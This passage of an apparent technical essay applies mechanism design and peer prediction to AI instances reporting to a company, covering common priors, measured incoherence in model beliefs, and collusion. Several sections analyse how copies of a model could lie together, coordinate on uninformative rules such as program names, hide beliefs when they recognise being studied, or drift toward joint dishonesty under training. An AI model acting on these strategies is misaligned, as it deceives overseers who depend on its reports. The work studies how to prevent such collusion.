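Only some of their results need a common prior. Auctions that give bidders no reason to use leaked bids keep working whatever the bidders believe about leaks, but the limit on revenue fails without a common prior.

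### When agents are unsure of each other's priors

In all these examples, the agents know each other's priors even when they disagree. Hanson points out that standard models always assume this, since they make every agent's prior common knowledge. If agents are unsure of each other's priors, even those whose beliefs about the world match the designer's list may not report truthfully.

The example with types H and L, using the original scores, shows how. An agent is an optimist if its prior probability of state 1 is above 5/7. An optimist of type H reports L, as shown above. An agent of either type does best to report L if it thinks the other will report H with probability above 5/6, and to report H if that probability is lower.

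Suppose agent 1 has the right prior but suspects that agent 2 is an optimist. If agent 1 has type L, it knows that agent 2 has type H. It would normally expect agent 2 to report H, but an optimist would report L. So if agent 1 thinks there is more than a 1/6 chance that agent 2 is an optimist, it does best to falsely report H.

Agent 2 may know that neither agent is an optimist and still think that agent 1 suspects agent 2 of being one. If agent 2 has type H, it expects agent 1 to have type H, and so to report H, with probability 2/3. With probability 1/3, agent 1 has type L and reports H only if it has this suspicion. If agent 2 assigns probability s to the suspicion, it expects a report of H with probability 2/3 + s/3. This exceeds 5/6 when s is above ½, and agent 2 then also makes a false report, L.

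Both agents now lie, although neither is an optimist. An agent of type L will also report H if it thinks there is more than a 1/6 chance that the other agent reasons like agent 2, and the chain can continue through further levels. Larger rewards don't help, because the score is the agents' only payoff, and scaling it up doesn't change which report earns more.

In the general model of Bergemann and colleagues, optimists, agents that suspect them, and agents that expect suspicion are separate types because their beliefs differ. A designer who listed all these types and their beliefs could score each one correctly. The scoring fails because the designer has listed only H and L, and each further level of suspicion would add to the list the designer needs.

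A common prior would limit how far suspicion could spread. Suppose an agent becomes an optimist by seeing a certain piece of evidence, and under the common prior each agent has a 1% chance of seeing it. Agent 1's probability that agent 2 is an optimist must then average 1% over everything agent 1 might learn, so it can exceed 1/6 at most 6% of the time. By the same reasoning, agent 2 can think agent 1 more likely than not to hold this suspicion at most 12% of the time. The limit loosens at each level, but at these early ones rare optimism can cause only fairly rare lies. Without a common prior there is no such limit, and on every job two agents can each be sure that the other suspects them, even if no optimist ever appears.

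But a designer can't find out whether agents have a common prior by questioning them about a single job. *Approximately Common Priors* (Lipman 1995) shows that if agents' priors differ but treat the same things as possible, a model with a common prior can reproduce their beliefs up to any finite level. The company could ask A what it thinks of B, what it thinks B thinks of A, and so on for any finite number of levels, and the answers would still be compatible with a common prior. To detect that the priors differ, it would have to compare the instances' beliefs with what happened over many jobs.

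## Whether AI instances share a prior

A company that runs AI instances can study their beliefs far more closely than an auctioneer can study a bidder's, because it can restart an instance and repeat a job as often as it likes. It also has reason to expect a common prior, since copies of one model have the same weights.

### One set of weights

Harsanyi's argument for the common prior was about people who have always had exactly the same information. No two people have, but A, B and C do have the same information until each opens its own module. This also answers Gul's doubt about whether agents ever held a prior at some earlier stage. The copies did go through such a stage, and the company can recreate it by starting a new instance and asking what it believes before it opens anything. If each copy treats what it reads as evidence and updates correctly, the copies share a prior.

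AI instances with identical weights may not share a prior. The weights fix how the model responds to each context, but its responses to different contexts may not be consistent with any single prior. A language model assigns each next word a probability based on the text so far, so it can assign one probability to a text that gives instance A's finding before instance B's, and a different probability to a text that gives the same findings in reverse order. Under a single prior the two probabilities would be equal, but nothing in the model's design ensures that they are.

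With two copies and two possible findings, a common prior can be built directly from the copies' beliefs. Suppose a copy with a light module gives probability s to the other copy finding a heavy one, and a copy with a heavy module gives probability t to the other finding a light one, where neither s nor t is 0 or 1. The prior gives each mixed combination a weight of 1, "both light" a weight of (1 − s)/s, and "both heavy" a weight of (1 − t)/t. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights produce exactly the beliefs described.

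With three findings, two copies can respond the same way to every finding and still have no common prior. Suppose the model's beliefs are as follows.

| Own finding | Other finds light | Other finds medium | Other finds heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Heavy | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Under a common prior, 0.3 times the probability of a light module must equal 0.2 times the probability of a medium one, because both products give the probability that A finds light and B finds medium. Medium modules must therefore be 1.5 times as common as light ones. Similarly, heavy modules must be 4/3 times as common as medium ones, and so twice as common as light ones. But the two entries of 0.1 require light and heavy modules to be equally common.

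The copies would therefore bet against each other. Suppose a copy with a light module wins 8 from a copy with a medium one, medium wins 6 from heavy, and heavy wins 21 from light. A copy with a light module expects to gain 0.3 × 8 − 0.1 × 21 = 0.3. A copy with a medium module expects to gain 0.8, and one with a heavy module 0.3. Whichever modules they have, both copies expect to gain, although the payments sum to zero.

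### Context that is not evidence

An instance's context also contains things that carry no information about the modules, such as its role, the wording of its instructions and the order of its files. If these change its beliefs, two copies with the same evidence will disagree the way people with different priors do.

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured the effect of wording using 240 premise-hypothesis pairs, each with one extra sentence that makes the hypothesis more likely and one that makes it less likely. Models gave the hypothesis a probability before and after reading an extra sentence, which was introduced with either "Here is something else you learned" or, for hearsay, "Someone said that". In all 15 model set-ups, the answers moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 set-ups, the movement was 2 to 9 points smaller for hearsay. The smaller movement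 could be good reasoning, since a careful reader would also discount hearsay. But in seven set-ups, hearsay also made the models more likely to move in the wrong direction, which is harder to justify as a discount.

The answers also depended on the format of the question. When Jhang asked for five weighted guesses instead of a single number, the share of answers at the ends of the scale fell by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. A company that based the stakes on A's stated belief would therefore set different stakes depending on how it asked.

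Some changes of wording carry no information, such as replacing a 90% chance of success with a 10% chance of failure. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that models gave different advice about risk when the same probabilities described losses instead of gains. Rewriting the prompts as conversation left the average difference unchanged. But advice depends on preferences as well as beliefs, and context can shift both. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), changing a model's deployment setting changed its stated preferences for 75.6% of the combinations of country and trait tested, while rewording changed them for 34.4%. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) examined probability estimates themselves. Paraphrasing did little harm, and an irrelevant administrative sentence moved the estimates only slightly, but presenting the same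 evidence in a different order could change them.

A company could test whether shifts in belief are responses to evidence by comparing A's average belief before and after it reads its module. Before opening the module, A should give probability ½ to B reporting "heavy". Afterwards it should give 2/3 or 1/3, equally often, so the average is still ½. If the average rose to 0.6, reading code would be making A more pessimistic, whatever the code contained. Statisticians call this requirement that the average stay the same the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses it to measure how far a model's initial belief predicts the direction of its later changes, which a Bayesian's initial belief shouldn't do at all. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which language models violated the property on artificial data.

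Long contexts can also make instances disagree. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B played repeated games, and its updates were about the right size at first but later became too small. If current models do the same, an instance near the end of a long job would give new evidence less weight than a fresh copy would, and the two would disagree after reading the same module.

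### Answers that do not fit together

To predict B's report, A has to infer how careful the team was, which it can't see, and then work out what that implies for the second module. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven frontier models on problems of this kind. In one set, a model saw a news source's track record and estimated how likely one of its reports was to be true. In separate conversations, the model also estimated how likely the source was to be careful, and how likely the report was to be true if the source was careful and if it was careless. By the law of total probability, the direct estimate should equal the average of the two conditional estimates, weighted by the model's probabilities that the source was careful or careless.

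The two best models came close, with average gaps of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate noise from inconsistencies that persist across wordings. Four models clearly had persistent gaps. GPT-6.1 Sol's were tiny, but those of DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 were equivalent to about 7 to 9 points for a probability near one half. All the models had small gaps on simple calculations that stated every number, but DeepSeek V4-Pro's persistent gaps were larger on problems that gave every number than on those that didn't. The worst gaps came from verbal descriptions of claims with several linked parts. Longer reasoning wasn't associated with smaller gaps, and the two most coherent models used far fewer words of reasoning than most of the others.

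In the repair example, the prize and penalty add up to 12, so an error of 2 percentage points in A's belief misprices the bet by about 0.24, and an error of 9 points misprices it by about 1.1, compared with a gain of 4 from lying. The company could tolerate either error, but if the modules were weakly correlated, the same errors would ruin the bet.

Other tests give less reassuring results, partly because the results depend on how researchers measure a model's beliefs. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) checked whether a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the average discrepancy was 0.12 when the model stated its probabilities in words and 0.29 when the researchers took them from the probabilities of its first word. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models, all now superseded, on another basic rule, that two things together can't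 be more likely than one of them alone. In English they broke it at most 10% of the time, though Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 15% of the time in Chinese. They did worse at ordering doses, and even in English got the order wrong in 28–33% of comparisons where a larger dose should have had a larger effect.

Reading beliefs from a model's internal activations doesn't remove the problem. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found exact coherence in at most 0.2% of cases. However, its test could count a discrepancy in the eighth decimal place as a failure, and for side bets the size of an error matters more than whether there is one.

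### Different training, and doubts about the others

Fine-tuning weakens the argument that instances share a prior because their weights are identical. If the company trains A on one client's tidy programs and B on another's messy ones, they will start the next job with different expectations. The two sets of programs could be treated as private evidence under the base model's prior only if A allowed for what B may have seen in training, and A's own training may not have taught it to do so. Training can also change a model's stated probabilities without giving it any evidence, for example if graders prefer confident answers.

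An instance may also doubt that it has peers. Suppose A has a heavy module but gives probability 0.3 to being in a test where the tester picks "B's report" by tossing a coin. Its probability of a match is then 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.617. Under the original bet, with its prize of 4 and penalty of 8, an honest heavy type now loses 0.6 on average, and a light type gains 0.6 by lying. If all three instances have the same doubt, they may still share a prior, because a prior can include the possibility of a test. The company's table omits that possibility, so the company would have to find out how strong the doubt is. The doubt would be harder to allow for if it came from details of each instance's context, such as a module that looks artificial.

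### What agents learn by training together

Shared experience might give even separately built models a common prior. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, ask what players learn about chance events and each other by playing the same game many times. They look for self-confirming equilibria, in which each player does what is best given its beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. If players see how every chance event turned out, their beliefs in any such equilibrium match the true frequencies, so they share a prior. Players who see nothing can keep whatever beliefs they started with, so they need not share one.

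In one of their examples, two players can each take a safe payoff of ¾ or bet on what a third player will do, winning 1 if right and nothing if wrong. The third player goes left or right equally often. One bettor thinks left has probability 0.9 and the other thinks right does, so at first both bet. If they can see what the third player does, they soon learn that each bet wins only half the time, and both take the safe payoff. Dekel and colleagues conclude that an equilibrium in which players know each other's strategies but disagree about chance events is hard to justify, because players who observe enough to learn the strategies usually learn the probabilities of the chance events too. A developer who trains A, B and C together and shows each of them the others' reports can therefore expect their forecasts of those reports to converge, as long as the jobs stay similar.

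A false belief can survive if it keeps an agent away from the evidence that would correct it. In another of their examples, a player who is sometimes timid and sometimes brave can go in or stay out. The timid type would gain on average by going in, but if it believes it would always lose, it stays out and never learns otherwise. The brave type goes in and learns its own prospects, but this doesn't correct the player's belief about the timid type's prospects.

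The same could happen in the repair example if instances can decline jobs. Suppose early experience leads A to believe that B reports "heavy" only half the time when A has a heavy module. A then expects to lose 2 on average from the bet, so it declines every heavy job. If A learns about B only through its own rewards, it will never discover that the correct figure is 2/3. Showing A the reports from jobs it declined would correct the mistake.

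Training on ordinary jobs cannot teach agents the frequency of events that never occur in those jobs, such as a peer having a hidden goal. Rewards also act on what an instance does, which may differ from the probability it states. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) therefore measures beliefs both by a model's answers and by the actions it chooses. A bet depends on the beliefs that guide an instance's actions.

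### Learning the beliefs by running the model

Whether or not the instances share a prior, the company can try to learn the belief map directly. It can restart A many times from the moment A found a heavy module, and ask in varied wordings how likely B is to report "heavy". Averaging the answers removes noise but not the persistent inconsistencies. The company can detect some of those by also asking for the answer in parts, as Potash did. When the direct answer was far from the one computed from the parts, it was on average two to five times as far from the truth, measured in log-odds, as when the two nearly agreed.

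If the instances' beliefs match real frequencies, the company can also estimate those beliefs from past jobs. About 340 jobs on which A found a heavy module would be enough to estimate how often B's finding matches, to within 5 percentage points. A designer who can narrow the possible distributions to a short list may need far less data. Fu and colleagues prove that the number of draws needed is one plus the number of candidate distributions, minus the number of those that are linearly independent.

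In the auction with values of 40 and 100, suppose the bidders know the probability that their values match, but the seller knows only that it is either 2/3 or 0.6. The two candidate distributions are linearly independent, so the seller needs 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 past pair of values. It charges each bidder the following entry fee, without revealing the past pair beforehand. A negative fee is a payment to the bidder.

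| | Other bids 100 | Other bids 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Past pair matched | −120 | 120 |
| Past pair differed | 360 | −300 |

If the probability of a match is 2/3, the average fee is (2/3)(−120) + (1/3)360 = 40 when the other bids 100, and −20 when the other bids 40, the same fees that took the full surplus before. If the probability is 0.6, the averages are 72 and −48, which take the full surplus in that case. So the seller never has to decide which candidate is right. Telling them apart reliably would require several hundred past pairs, and Fu and colleagues show that this number can grow with the inverse square of the difference between the candidates.

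This requires larger stakes, up to 360 instead of 40. The seller is also at risk if the true frequencies are not on the list. If the values matched 80% of the time, for example, a low bidder would expect to pay 24 to enter an auction in which it gains nothing. A past job is a draw from the true frequencies, so it helps with an AI instance only if the instance's beliefs follow those frequencies.

*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* starts without a list. At first, an outside expert supplies the right answers, and the mechanism pays agents for matching them. It then uses past reports to estimate how each agent's observations relate to a peer's, and pays the agent according to the peer's report. Under each payment rule, honesty is the best strategy for every distribution close enough to the estimate. The mechanism revises the rule at intervals that double in length, and reduces the safety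 margin as data accumulate. The total overpayment grows roughly with the square root of the number of jobs, so the average per job shrinks towards zero. No adaptive mechanism can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

An example in the paper shows the benefit of the margin. Two agents label images correctly 90% of the time, at an effort cost of 0.1. The cheapest rule pays each of them 5/32 if their labels agree and charges each 5/32 if they don't, which on average just covers the effort. If their accuracy is really 80%, the average payment falls to about 0.056, so they stop working. A rule that pays or charges 1 instead keeps them working and honest at any accuracy above about 66%.

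In 1,000 simulated runs of a million jobs each, honesty was always an agent's best choice, though the mechanism needed the right answers for roughly the first 100,000 jobs. The simulation programmed the agents to be honest and tested whether a lie would ever have earned a larger reward. The theory also assumes that agents care only about their reward on the current job. An agent that looked further ahead might lie early to distort the estimates and earn more later.

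### Beliefs that a model conceals

A has the same temptation if the company simply asks it for the probability that its finding matches B's. Suppose A thinks the probability is 2/3 but says 0.6. The company then offers a prize of 8 and a penalty of 12, and A gains an average of 1.33 on every job where its module is heavy and it reports this honestly. A quadratic score with a weight of 1 would penalise the misstatement by only 2 × (1/15)² = 0.009. The company would have to multiply the score by 150 to offset the gain from one such job, and by more if it used the answer to set the stakes for many jobs.

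Repeating the question only gives a more precise estimate of what the model is willing to say. If the model recognises when researchers are studying it, and answers or chooses differently at those times, a thousand runs can all be wrong in the same way. Past jobs don't reveal its beliefs either, since the company sees only reports, so the adaptive mechanism has to keep its agents honest throughout, starting with a period when the right answers are available. Sampling can therefore measure the beliefs of an instance that has no reason to hide them, or that can't tell when hiding them would matter. For a strategic model, the company needs outcomes that the model can't influence, or a mechanism that depends less on its beliefs.

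### Large pools with different priors

Two results offer mechanisms of this kind. Qiu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that a large and varied pool can make up for differences in priors. Each participant and each expert model draws its prior independently from the same population of priors, and the method averages the experts' probabilities before it takes the logarithm. With probability 1 − δ, no agent can then gain more than ε by abandoning honesty, if the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

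(16(I + L)/ε) · log((I + L)/ε + K/δ).

K is the number of possible answers. I is an upper bound on how much one participant's answer can reveal about another's under any prior, and L is an upper bound on how far two priors can differ on the probability of an answer. Both I and L bound logarithms of probability ratios.

Suppose a question has four possible answers and no agent gives any of them a probability below 1%. I and L are then at most about 4.6 each. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 7,500 participants and the same number of experts. The published proof contains a term with ε² where the theorem has ε. Replacing ε with ε² throughout raises the requirement to about 100,000. Multiplying the score by about 17, as the repair example requires, turns an ε of 0.1 into a possible gain of 1.7.

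Copies don't count towards these numbers, because a thousand copies of one model amount to one draw from the population of priors. The company would need thousands of models with independently drawn priors, which models trained on much the same text don't have.

The guarantee is also "ex ante", meaning that honesty is best on average over the priors an agent might draw, but may not be best for an agent that already has one. Suppose one agent in ten thinks that findings differ two times in three, while the rest think they match two times in three. The averaged experts then give a match a probability of 0.63, and one of the unusual agents gains about 0.18 by reporting the opposite of what it found. A larger pool doesn't remove this gain, because adding experts only makes the average more stable.

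The experiments support the general idea on a smaller scale. Scores distinguished honest from deceptive participants better when there were more participants. Groups of experts tended to outperform their best member, and this advantage grew with group size.

### Many similar tasks

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, removes the need for a shared prior in another way. Chen and colleagues later used the determinant scores from her method for AI judges. The method needs two agents and at least twice as many tasks as there are possible answers, so four tasks are enough when the answers are "light" and "heavy".

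The method works because a lie has the same proportional effect under every prior. Suppose A reports a light module as heavy with probability r and is otherwise honest. The expected determinant of each batch is then multiplied by 1 − r. The payment is the product of two batches' determinants, so its expected value is multiplied by (1 − r)². If A thinks the findings match with probability 0.9 and B thinks 0.6, they expect very different payments, but each expects to lose the same share from the same lie. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains why Kong didn't use ordinary mutual information, which can't be estimated exactly without bias from any fixed number of tasks.

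The tasks must look alike in advance and be independent of each other. Modules written by the same team are not independent, so the company would have to use four unrelated programs, with A reading one module of each and B reading another. Kong also assumes that the agents don't communicate and that each follows the same strategy on every task. Copies make the same-strategy assumption easier to satisfy, because the company can give every task to a fresh instance with the same prompt.

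The theorem leaves out other reasons to lie. When agents have them, the company again needs to know something about the agents' beliefs. With four programs and a probability of 2/3 that findings match, an honest agent's expected payment is 1/36. Calling every module heavy would earn A an extra 8 on average, so the company would have to multiply the payments by 288 to offset that gain. If A thinks the probability is only 0.6, the multiplier has to be 800. The company therefore needs to know a lower limit on the correlation each agent believes in, but not the whole belief map.

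However large the multiplier, A can swap its labels throughout without changing its score, like Chen and colleagues' judges. In the repair example, this gains A nothing as long as light and heavy modules are equally common, since it earns 4 more on each light module and 4 less on each heavy one. If 60% of modules were light, swapping would earn A an extra 0.8 per module on average without lowering its score. The company would have to inspect a few modules itself to rule this out.

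Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias calls Kong's mechanism a substantial advance, but objects that it still works only if telling the truth is the easiest way for agents to coordinate their answers. Copies with the same weights may have easier ways to coordinate.

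## Whether AI instances would lie together

In an equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its report while the others keep theirs. The theorems on side bets show that truthful reporting is an equilibrium, but there can be other equilibria that the agents may prefer. In the matching bet, an agent earns x when the two reports match and pays qx/(1 − q) when they differ. Honest agents earn 0 on average, because their signals sometimes differ. Two agents that always report "high" earn x every time, and neither gains by being the only one to switch back to truthful reports.

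The same thing can happen in the repair example. If A and B always report "heavy", the company pays each of them 6 for the repair and 4 for the match. It then keeps 2 per repair, compared with 8 if they are honest and 6 if it offers no bets. Agents gain more by lying together when their signals are weakly correlated, because the prize for matching has to be larger. If signals match only 51% of the time, two agents that always give the same report collect 24.5 times the value of the lie on every job.

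*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings that covers settings like the matching example, with two agents, one question and two possible answers. Jurca and Faltings showed that if the agents report only their answers and the payment rule makes honesty an equilibrium, there is always another equilibrium that pays more and in which the answers carry no information. Experiments with people give mixed evidence about how much this matters. Shnayder and colleagues note that uninformative answers didn't seem to be a problem in one study, but its questions had many possible answers, which makes it harder to settle on the same one.

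The example by Bergemann and colleagues with types H and L has a different kind of bad equilibrium. If one agent always reports L and the other always reports H, the first scores 1 and the second 1/9, and neither can score higher by changing only its own report. The human then gets action 0 every time, which is right half the time, as often as with no mechanism. Bergemann and colleagues prove that truth is an equilibrium, but they leave the stronger goal of getting the designer's outcome in every equilibrium to future work. Copies with the same goal don't have opposite biases, but for two agents that do, Bergemann and colleagues give a mechanism with only one equilibrium. If the biases are equal and opposite, that mechanism also resists collusion well, since two agents that maximised their combined payoff would still choose numbers close to the truth.

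### Agreements to lie

If agents can make binding agreements, they can also lie in ways that are not part of any equilibrium. In the auction with entry fees, bidding truthfully is best whatever the other bidder does. But suppose both bidders agree to bid 40 regardless of their values. The winner pays 40 and each bidder receives 20 through the entry fee, so the seller gives up the object and nets nothing. A bidder who values the object at 100 would rather break the agreement and win for certain, so the bidders need a way to enforce it.

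In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, Laffont and Martimort (2000) study agreements of this kind. In their model, a government decides how much of a public good to provide to two agents, who each place either a high or a low value on it, and these values are positively correlated. Once both agents have agreed to take part, an outsider who doesn't know their values offers them a side contract that specifies their reports and any payments between them. The contract is binding if both accept, but if either refuses, each reports as it likes. Laffont and Martimort don't model how the contract is enforced, and treat it as a shortcut for repeated dealings and an upper limit on what collusion can achieve.

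Without collusion, any positive correlation lets the government provide the ideal amount and leave the agents no rent, as in Crémer and McLean's auctions. With collusion, agents with high values usually keep a rent, and the government provides less than the ideal amount. As the correlation shrinks to zero, the outcome with collusion moves smoothly towards the one for independent types, whereas the outcome without collusion jumps to it at zero.

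Large bets can give AI instances a reason to collude, as the repair example shows. The company pays A and B a total of 20 if both report "heavy", 4 if both report "light", and 0 if they differ. Two instances that can share their findings and divide the money will report "heavy" every time. To stop this, the company has to pay the same total for every combination of reports. Any bet between the two is then zero-sum, so it can't deter both from lying. If the company orders every repair, it again has to pay each instance 6, whatever the instance reports.

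When the agents' types almost always match, Laffont and Martimort find that the government can do nearly as well as without collusion. It provides nothing when the reports differ, and it loses little by this because honest reports rarely differ. This breaks up the coalition only because neither agent can prove its value to the other. If they could, the government would have to ignore much of what they report, and in the limit it would do no better than with a single agent. Copies that read the same evidence, or that can inspect each other's logs, come close to having such proof. Keeping their contexts separate therefore gives a company some protection against side agreements, though not against copies that arrive at the same lie independently.

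### Selling the job to the agents

Che and Kim (2006), in *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation*, reply that the damage from collusion largely disappears with more than two agents. They guarantee the designer a fixed surplus and leave the agents the rest, so the agents can't take anything from the designer by lying together.

Che and Kim's first example has a buyer and two suppliers, whose costs are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction, the lower bid wins and the buyer pays the higher bid, which is 2/3 on average. If the suppliers collude, one of them can bid 1, and the buyer then pays 1. Che and Kim instead have the buyer pay exactly 2/3 to the losing bidder, who must pay the winner the amount the winner bid. A supplier with cost c now bids 1/2 + c/3, so the cheaper supplier still gets the job. The suppliers have no reason to collude,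 because they receive 2/3 between them whatever they bid and the cheaper one already does the work.

With correlated types, the designer has to fix the total payment while keeping each type's expected payment, for the truth and for every lie, the same as in the original mechanism. With two agents, there are too few payments to adjust. If each has two types, there are 8 payments and 12 equations to satisfy. Adding a third agent with three types gives 36 payments and 29 equations. Che and Kim show that for almost all priors a solution exists with at least four agents, or with three if one of them has more than two types. The designer can then usually extract the full surplus even if all the agents collude.

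This result usually does not cover three instances with two types each, but the symmetric prior in the repair example allows a solution. These payments include the pay for the repair, and a negative number means the instance pays.

| Number of "heavy" reports | Paid to each that reports "heavy" | Paid to each that reports "light" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | −8 | 10 | 12 |
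| 2 | 16 | −20 | 12 |
| 3 | 4 | – | 12 |

If the others are honest, a heavy type that reports honestly expects to be paid 6 and a light type expects 2, which is what their repairs cost. A light type that claims to be heavy also expects 2, so it gains nothing by lying. The company keeps 8 per repair on average, as it did with two honest instances. It also pays 12 in total whatever A, B and C agree to report.

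The scheme works only if the coalition includes everyone. Suppose A and B always report "heavy" while C stays honest. When C has a heavy module, A and B receive 4 each, and when it has a light one, they receive 16 each. Their average rises from 4 to 10, and C pays for it. Che and Kim acknowledge that Laffont and Martimort's problem returns when a pair colludes and types are correlated. They also assume that the agents are risk-neutral and form the coalition only after accepting the mechanism. The assumption about timing suits AI instances that can't refuse to take part.

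They also assume that the designer's payoff depends on the decision and the payments, but not directly on what the agents know. This assumption matters more for AI. If all three instances always report "heavy", each receives 4 and none gains by reporting "light". The company pays no more than before but learns nothing about the modules, which is harmless if it only wants the repairs done. A company that asks its instances whether a program is safe to release, or whether they have hidden goals, needs true answers, which a fixed total payment doesn't guarantee.

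### Comparing reports across tasks

Researchers in peer prediction have tried to deter uninformative reports directly. Shnayder and colleagues build on a mechanism that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh designed for questions with two possible answers. Their version, Correlated Agreement, works with any number of answers. In the repair example, A would read the first module of several unrelated programs, and B would read the second module of several, with at least one program assigned to both.

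1. The company picks a program that both have reported on. It also picks two other programs, one that A has reported on and a different one that B has reported on. The instances don't know which programs it will pick.
2. It checks whether their two reports on the shared program go together. Two reports go together if the findings they describe occur in the same program more often than they would by chance.
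3. It checks in the same way whether A's report on one of the other programs goes with B's report on the other.
4. Each instance earns 1 if the reports on the shared program go together, and loses 1 if the reports on the two different programs do.

When the only possible reports are "light" and "heavy", two reports go together if they match. Honest instances then earn 1/6 on average, as they did under Zhang and colleagues' method. If both instances always report "heavy", their reports match both on the shared program and across programs, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0.

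Subtler joint strategies don't beat honest reporting either. Each pair of findings has a difference, which is the probability that they occur in the same program minus the probability that they would occur together by chance. Reports that go together score 1 and others score 0, so the expected score is the sum of the differences for the pairs of findings that lead to reports that go together. Honest reports include every positive difference and no negative one, so no other pair of rules for turning findings into reports can score higher on average, even if the agents choose the rules together. An agent that ignores its finding scores zero on average whatever the other does, because the differences for any one finding add up to zero.

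Rewarding only exact matches doesn't have this property when there are more than two answers. Suppose the company divides light jobs into "trivial" and "light", each of which makes up a quarter of all jobs. Two modules of one program are both trivial with probability 1/10, and both light with the same probability. The first is trivial and the second light with probability 1/15, slightly more than the 1/16 expected by chance, and the reverse is equally likely. If the score counted only exact matches, instances would earn 0.158 by reporting honestly and 0.167 by calling every trivial job "light". Correlated Agreement also counts "trivial" paired with "light" as a match, so honest instances already earn 0.167.

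Shnayder and colleagues checked how common this problem is in 325,523 students' assessments of each other's work in online courses. Rewarding exact matches was safe for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with more. Correlated Agreement needs only a list of which answers tend to occur together, and with enough tasks it can estimate that list from the reports. It splits the tasks in half and uses the list estimated from each half to score the other.

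Instances can still misreport in some ways without penalty. They can call every trivial job "light", because the mechanism no longer distinguishes the two answers. Both instances can also swap their labels throughout, as they can under Kong's mechanism. In roughly half of the course questions, some answers were indistinguishable in this way.

A more serious gap is that agents can base their reports on something other than what the designer asked about. Shnayder and colleagues mention students who might grade an essay by its length, and image labelers who might go by the colour of the top-left pixel. In the repair example, suppose A and B both report "heavy" whenever the program's name begins with a letter from A to M, and half of the names do. They always match on a shared program and match half the time across programs, so they earn 1/2, three times as much as honest instances. Two people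 would have to agree on such a rule, but copies of a model might each think of it separately. If the company thinks of this rule, it can block it by comparing only programs whose names fall in the same half of the alphabet. Checking some reports against the modules would help against rules it hasn't thought of.

Shnayder and colleagues also assume that agents care only about the score, but A gains 4 by reporting a light module as heavy. To outweigh that gain, the company again has to multiply the score by more than 12. That is enough whether one or both instances always report "heavy", because the score falls to zero in either case. Under the original bet, two instances could profit greatly by lying together, although one could not profit by lying alone.

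### One update changes every copy

In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its behaviour while the others keep theirs fixed. But training AI copies that share weights changes all of them at once. Whether this leads them to lie together depends on which reward the developer uses to reinforce each report.

Suppose first that training reinforces each report according to what that instance itself earned, and that the original bet has slightly higher stakes, with a prize of 5 for matching "heavy" reports and a penalty of 10 when only one instance reports "heavy". If B is honest, A loses 1 on average by reporting a light module as "heavy". But B is a copy of A, so it lies as often as A does. While the copies lie about fewer than 10% of their light modules, training makes lies rarer. Above 10%, a lie matches another "heavy" report often enough to earn more than the truth, so training reinforces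 lying and the copies drift towards always reporting "heavy". For a prize of s and a penalty of 2s, the threshold is a lie rate of 1/2 − 2/s.

| Prize | Penalty | Lie rate above which training reinforces lying |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0% |
| 5 | 10 | 10% |
| 8 | 16 | 25% |
| 40 | 80 | 45% |

Higher stakes give the developer more room for error, but never more than 50%. A model that starts out mostly honest can stay honest, but one that starts out mostly dishonest becomes more dishonest.

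Suppose the developer reinforces each report according to the total that A and B earned. If both are otherwise honest, A still loses 1 on average by lying about a light module. But B has a heavy module one time in three, and A's lie then turns B's penalty of 10 into a prize of 5. B therefore gains 5 on average, and the pair gains 4. Changing the stakes doesn't help, because the bet gives B whatever it takes from A, which leaves the 4 that A would gain from lying without the bet. Honesty is therefore unstable from the start. In the example with types H and L, training on the total would lead both agents to report H every time, and each would score 7/9 instead of the honest average of 2/3. Always reporting H isn't an equilibrium, since either agent could raise its own score by reporting L.

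Correlated Agreement does better under both kinds of training because both instances receive the same score, so A's lie lowers B's score as much as A's. With a multiplier above 12, the lie lowers each score by more than the 4 that A gains from lying, so the pair's combined score falls by more than 8. The copies would still gain from the rule based on program names under either kind of training, if they ever found it.

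A developer who uses peer scoring should therefore credit each instance with its own score and start from a model that is already mostly honest. In related simulations of learning by Shnayder and colleagues, strategies spread when they earned more than average. Truthful reporting was much more stable under mechanisms that gave it the highest payoff.

### What a copy expects of the others

A copy that cares about its reward may also reason about the other copies when it reports. Suppose A has a light module, the stakes are 5 and 10, and A can't communicate with B. Lying gives A a higher expected reward if A thinks B lies about more than 10% of light modules. Two theories of rational choice disagree about how A should work out the probability that B lies.

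Under causal decision theory, A should consider only what its report will cause. A's report doesn't affect B's, so A should estimate how often B lies and use the same estimate whether it considers lying or telling the truth. If A expects B to be honest, it should be honest too. Under evidential decision theory, A should treat its own choice as evidence about B's. B has the same weights and similar instructions, so if A decides to lie, B has probably decided the same. A should then lie if deciding to lie would raise its probability that B lies about a light module to more than 10%, which seems likely when B is a copy.

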